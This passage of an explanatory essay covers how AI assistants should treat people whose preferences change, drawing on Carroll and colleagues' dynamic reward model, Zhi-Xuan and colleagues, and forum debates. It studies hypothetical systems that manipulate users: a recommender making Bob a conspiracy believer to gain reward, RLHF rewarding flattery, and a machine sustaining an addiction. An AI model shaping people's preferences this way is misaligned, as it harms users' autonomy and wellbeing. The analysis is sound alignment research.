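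It seems natural to count Alice's later preferences only if she came to them legitimately, without deception or pressure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant would need such a distinction, but nobody has a good general definition of it. It may be hard to apply to Alice, whose assistant may never have told her anything false.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. With equal weight on her first and last tastes, the four cups are worth −0.25, so she should stick to tea. If her last taste gets 54% of the weight, she should drink the coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is hard to say what the weights should be, and that the method treats a person as a collection of moments instead of someone with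 one life to lead.

A more ambitious answer is to serve the preferences she would have after learning and reflection. This idea has a long history in ethics. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral judgements should follow the reactions of an ideal observer who knows everything. Peter Railton's 1986 version, which is closer to an assistant's job, holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of herself would want her to want, given her actual situation. For example, an expert skier would choose the steepest slope for herself but a gentle one for the beginner she used to be.

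Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI system should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wished to be. He meant this for humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that it applies equally to one person.

Nobody can consult this better-informed person, and there may be more than one possible version of her. David Sobel (1994) argued that some ways of living can't be compared from a single, fully informed point of view. For instance, part of the experience of living in a closed religious community may be never having known anything else, and an adviser who has experienced every other life can't know what that is like. The order of learning may matter too. A woman who reads the case for having children before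 the case against might settle on a different view from one who reads them in the opposite order.

Yudkowsky's reply was to act where the extrapolated wishes agree and do little where they diverge. That is safe, but it may leave an assistant unable to help with the decisions a person finds hardest. Another reply is to idealise the person less. To find out whether a woman would like durian, an assistant only needs to imagine her after one bite, not after she has learned everything.

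A third reply is that people have preferences about how to reflect, and a machine could learn those. The AI researcher Paul Christiano attributed this view to Russell in the discussion below Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), but warned that he might have misunderstood it. For example, someone might want to hear both sides, sleep on it and talk to her sister before deciding, and the machine would help her do that without knowing her conclusion in advance. In the same discussion, Wei Dai worried that many people don't know how to find out what their values are, or think they know and are wrong. If so, a machine that copied their way of reflecting would copy the mistake.

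### Eight objectives for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues turned these answers into mathematics to see what an assistant would do under each. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, extends the standard model of planning over several steps. It has five parts: the situations s, the person's possible cognitive states θ, the assistant's actions a, a rule for what happens next, and a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. The rule is

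T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability of the next situation and the person's next cognitive state. The assistant's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. If no single policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In the main example, an AI system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to seeing the conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to seeing more. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

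Suppose the system acts ten times and maximises its total reward, with Bob judging each action when it happens. Doing nothing earns 100 points. Showing him conspiracy theories every time loses 100 at first but earns 900 afterwards, for a total of 800, so the system shows them and Bob comes to believe them. If the system instead maximises his final judgement of the whole period, it still shows him conspiracy theories every time, and scores 1,000.

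Using Bob's initial judgement protects him if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a believer, the system will try to keep him one. Using a person's initial judgement also doesn't always leave him as he was. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is. The table lists all eight objectives the researchers compared.

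| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes Bob a believer |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Makes Bob a believer, even with only one action |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps a believer a believer, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Can't help people improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
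| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system mustn't alter how the person develops | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait that people later regret |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer picks | The designer may pick wrongly, and serving that version can still turn the person into another |
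| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows nothing but inaction |

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable", which means that every version of the person must find the system's policy at least as good as having no help:

expected reward of the policy under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another. ParetoUD would let a route planner tell the commuter about the bridge, since every version of her wants a short trip. It never lets the system show Bob conspiracy theories, because each showing leaves his natural self 110 points worse off than doing nothing would.

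Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is exercising, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges, even those she gets when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any objective that depends only on those numbers must treat them alike, and either leads Bob to believe the conspiracy theories or leaves Diana on the sofa. Most people would want to avoid both outcomes because of what they understand about conspiracy theories and exercise, which the numbers don't include.

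Carroll and colleagues accept that the model could include more information, such as whether the influence involves deception, but they doubt that designers could ever list everything relevant. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions would change them. Even with this knowledge, the problem has no good solution in their model, and it is harder for real systems, which have to learn both.

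Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With fewer than three actions, making Bob a believer isn't worth the initial loss under real-time reward. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for how clickbait reduces trust later.

### Would assuming fixed values prevent manipulation?

If an assistant believes that R can't change, it seems to have no reason to try to change R. Christiano made this argument in reply to Armstrong. When an assistant treats a person's values as fixed before it acts, anything she does is evidence about those values, and the assistant can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a particular direction by influencing her.

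Another commenter, jessicata, worked through a stark example. A machine assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, in which case a dose is worth 5 points to her, and a 60% chance that she dislikes it, in which case a dose is worth −5. It also assigns an 80% chance that she will report her taste correctly, whether or not she has tried heroin. A dose has an expected value of −1 and wouldn't make her report more informative, so the machine doesn't give her one.

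This protection depends on the machine being wrong about heroin, which changes what people want. Suppose she takes some for another reason and then reports that she likes it. The machine's belief that she liked it all along rises from 40% to 73%, and it now expects another dose to be worth 2.3 points. It therefore has a reason to continue an addiction that, under the same assumption, it had no reason to start. Armstrong added that if the machine could predict the change and treated everything she did as rational, it could conclude that she really preferred heroin once someone had forced it on her.

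Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward systems for changing them. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, which concerns a different kind of machine, one that reasons explicitly about a person's fixed values. Recommendation systems that learn by trial and error don't reason this way. If turning users into conspiracy theorists gets more clicks, training will favour it, whatever the engineers believe about preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare such systems to real-time reward. They compare RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have swayed them.

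### Serving a role instead of a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. In their account, people first evaluate options by standards such as whether a film is funny or a friend is being honest. They then weigh these evaluations against each other, sometimes without reaching an answer, and finally act. A preference is the result of this process on one occasion. One person may start choosing quieter restaurants because she has begun to value conversation, and another because her hearing has changed. An assistant given these reasons can infer that only the second person might welcome a noisy restaurant with good headsets.

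When a person's values may change, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to follow a shared standard of good assistance. It would admit that it is unsure what the person wants, help them make informed choices without pretending to know which option is best when the choice is hard, leave them free to explore and change, and avoid manipulating them. People already judge teachers and doctors by standards like these, although nobody has a formula for how a student's values ought to change. The idea also resembles some current practice, since developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

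The drawback is that someone must set the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that everyone affected should negotiate it, and they leave open what counts as an acceptable way for values to change. Their approach replaces a formula that engineers choose with a rule that people can argue about and revise. An assistant can't use it to determine whether soothing Alice's worries was kind or manipulative.

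Kanwal and Tran argue that designers must manage how an AI system changes people's preferences over time. They describe four layers of preferences, from passing wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values, and include all four in what designers must manage. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed by people on reflection. This at least requires designers to measure how their products change people. But requiring endorsement raises the earlier question again, since final Alice endorses her new diet and initial Alice doesn't.

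Designers also can't avoid the problem by building an assistant that has no influence. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system makes some actions easier and others harder for the people who use it, and so affects what those people come to want. If the choir singer had asked an assistant to find him some company when he moved to town, it could have suggested the choir, a football team or the pub quiz. He would have made friends at any of them, but each would probably have led him to care about different things.
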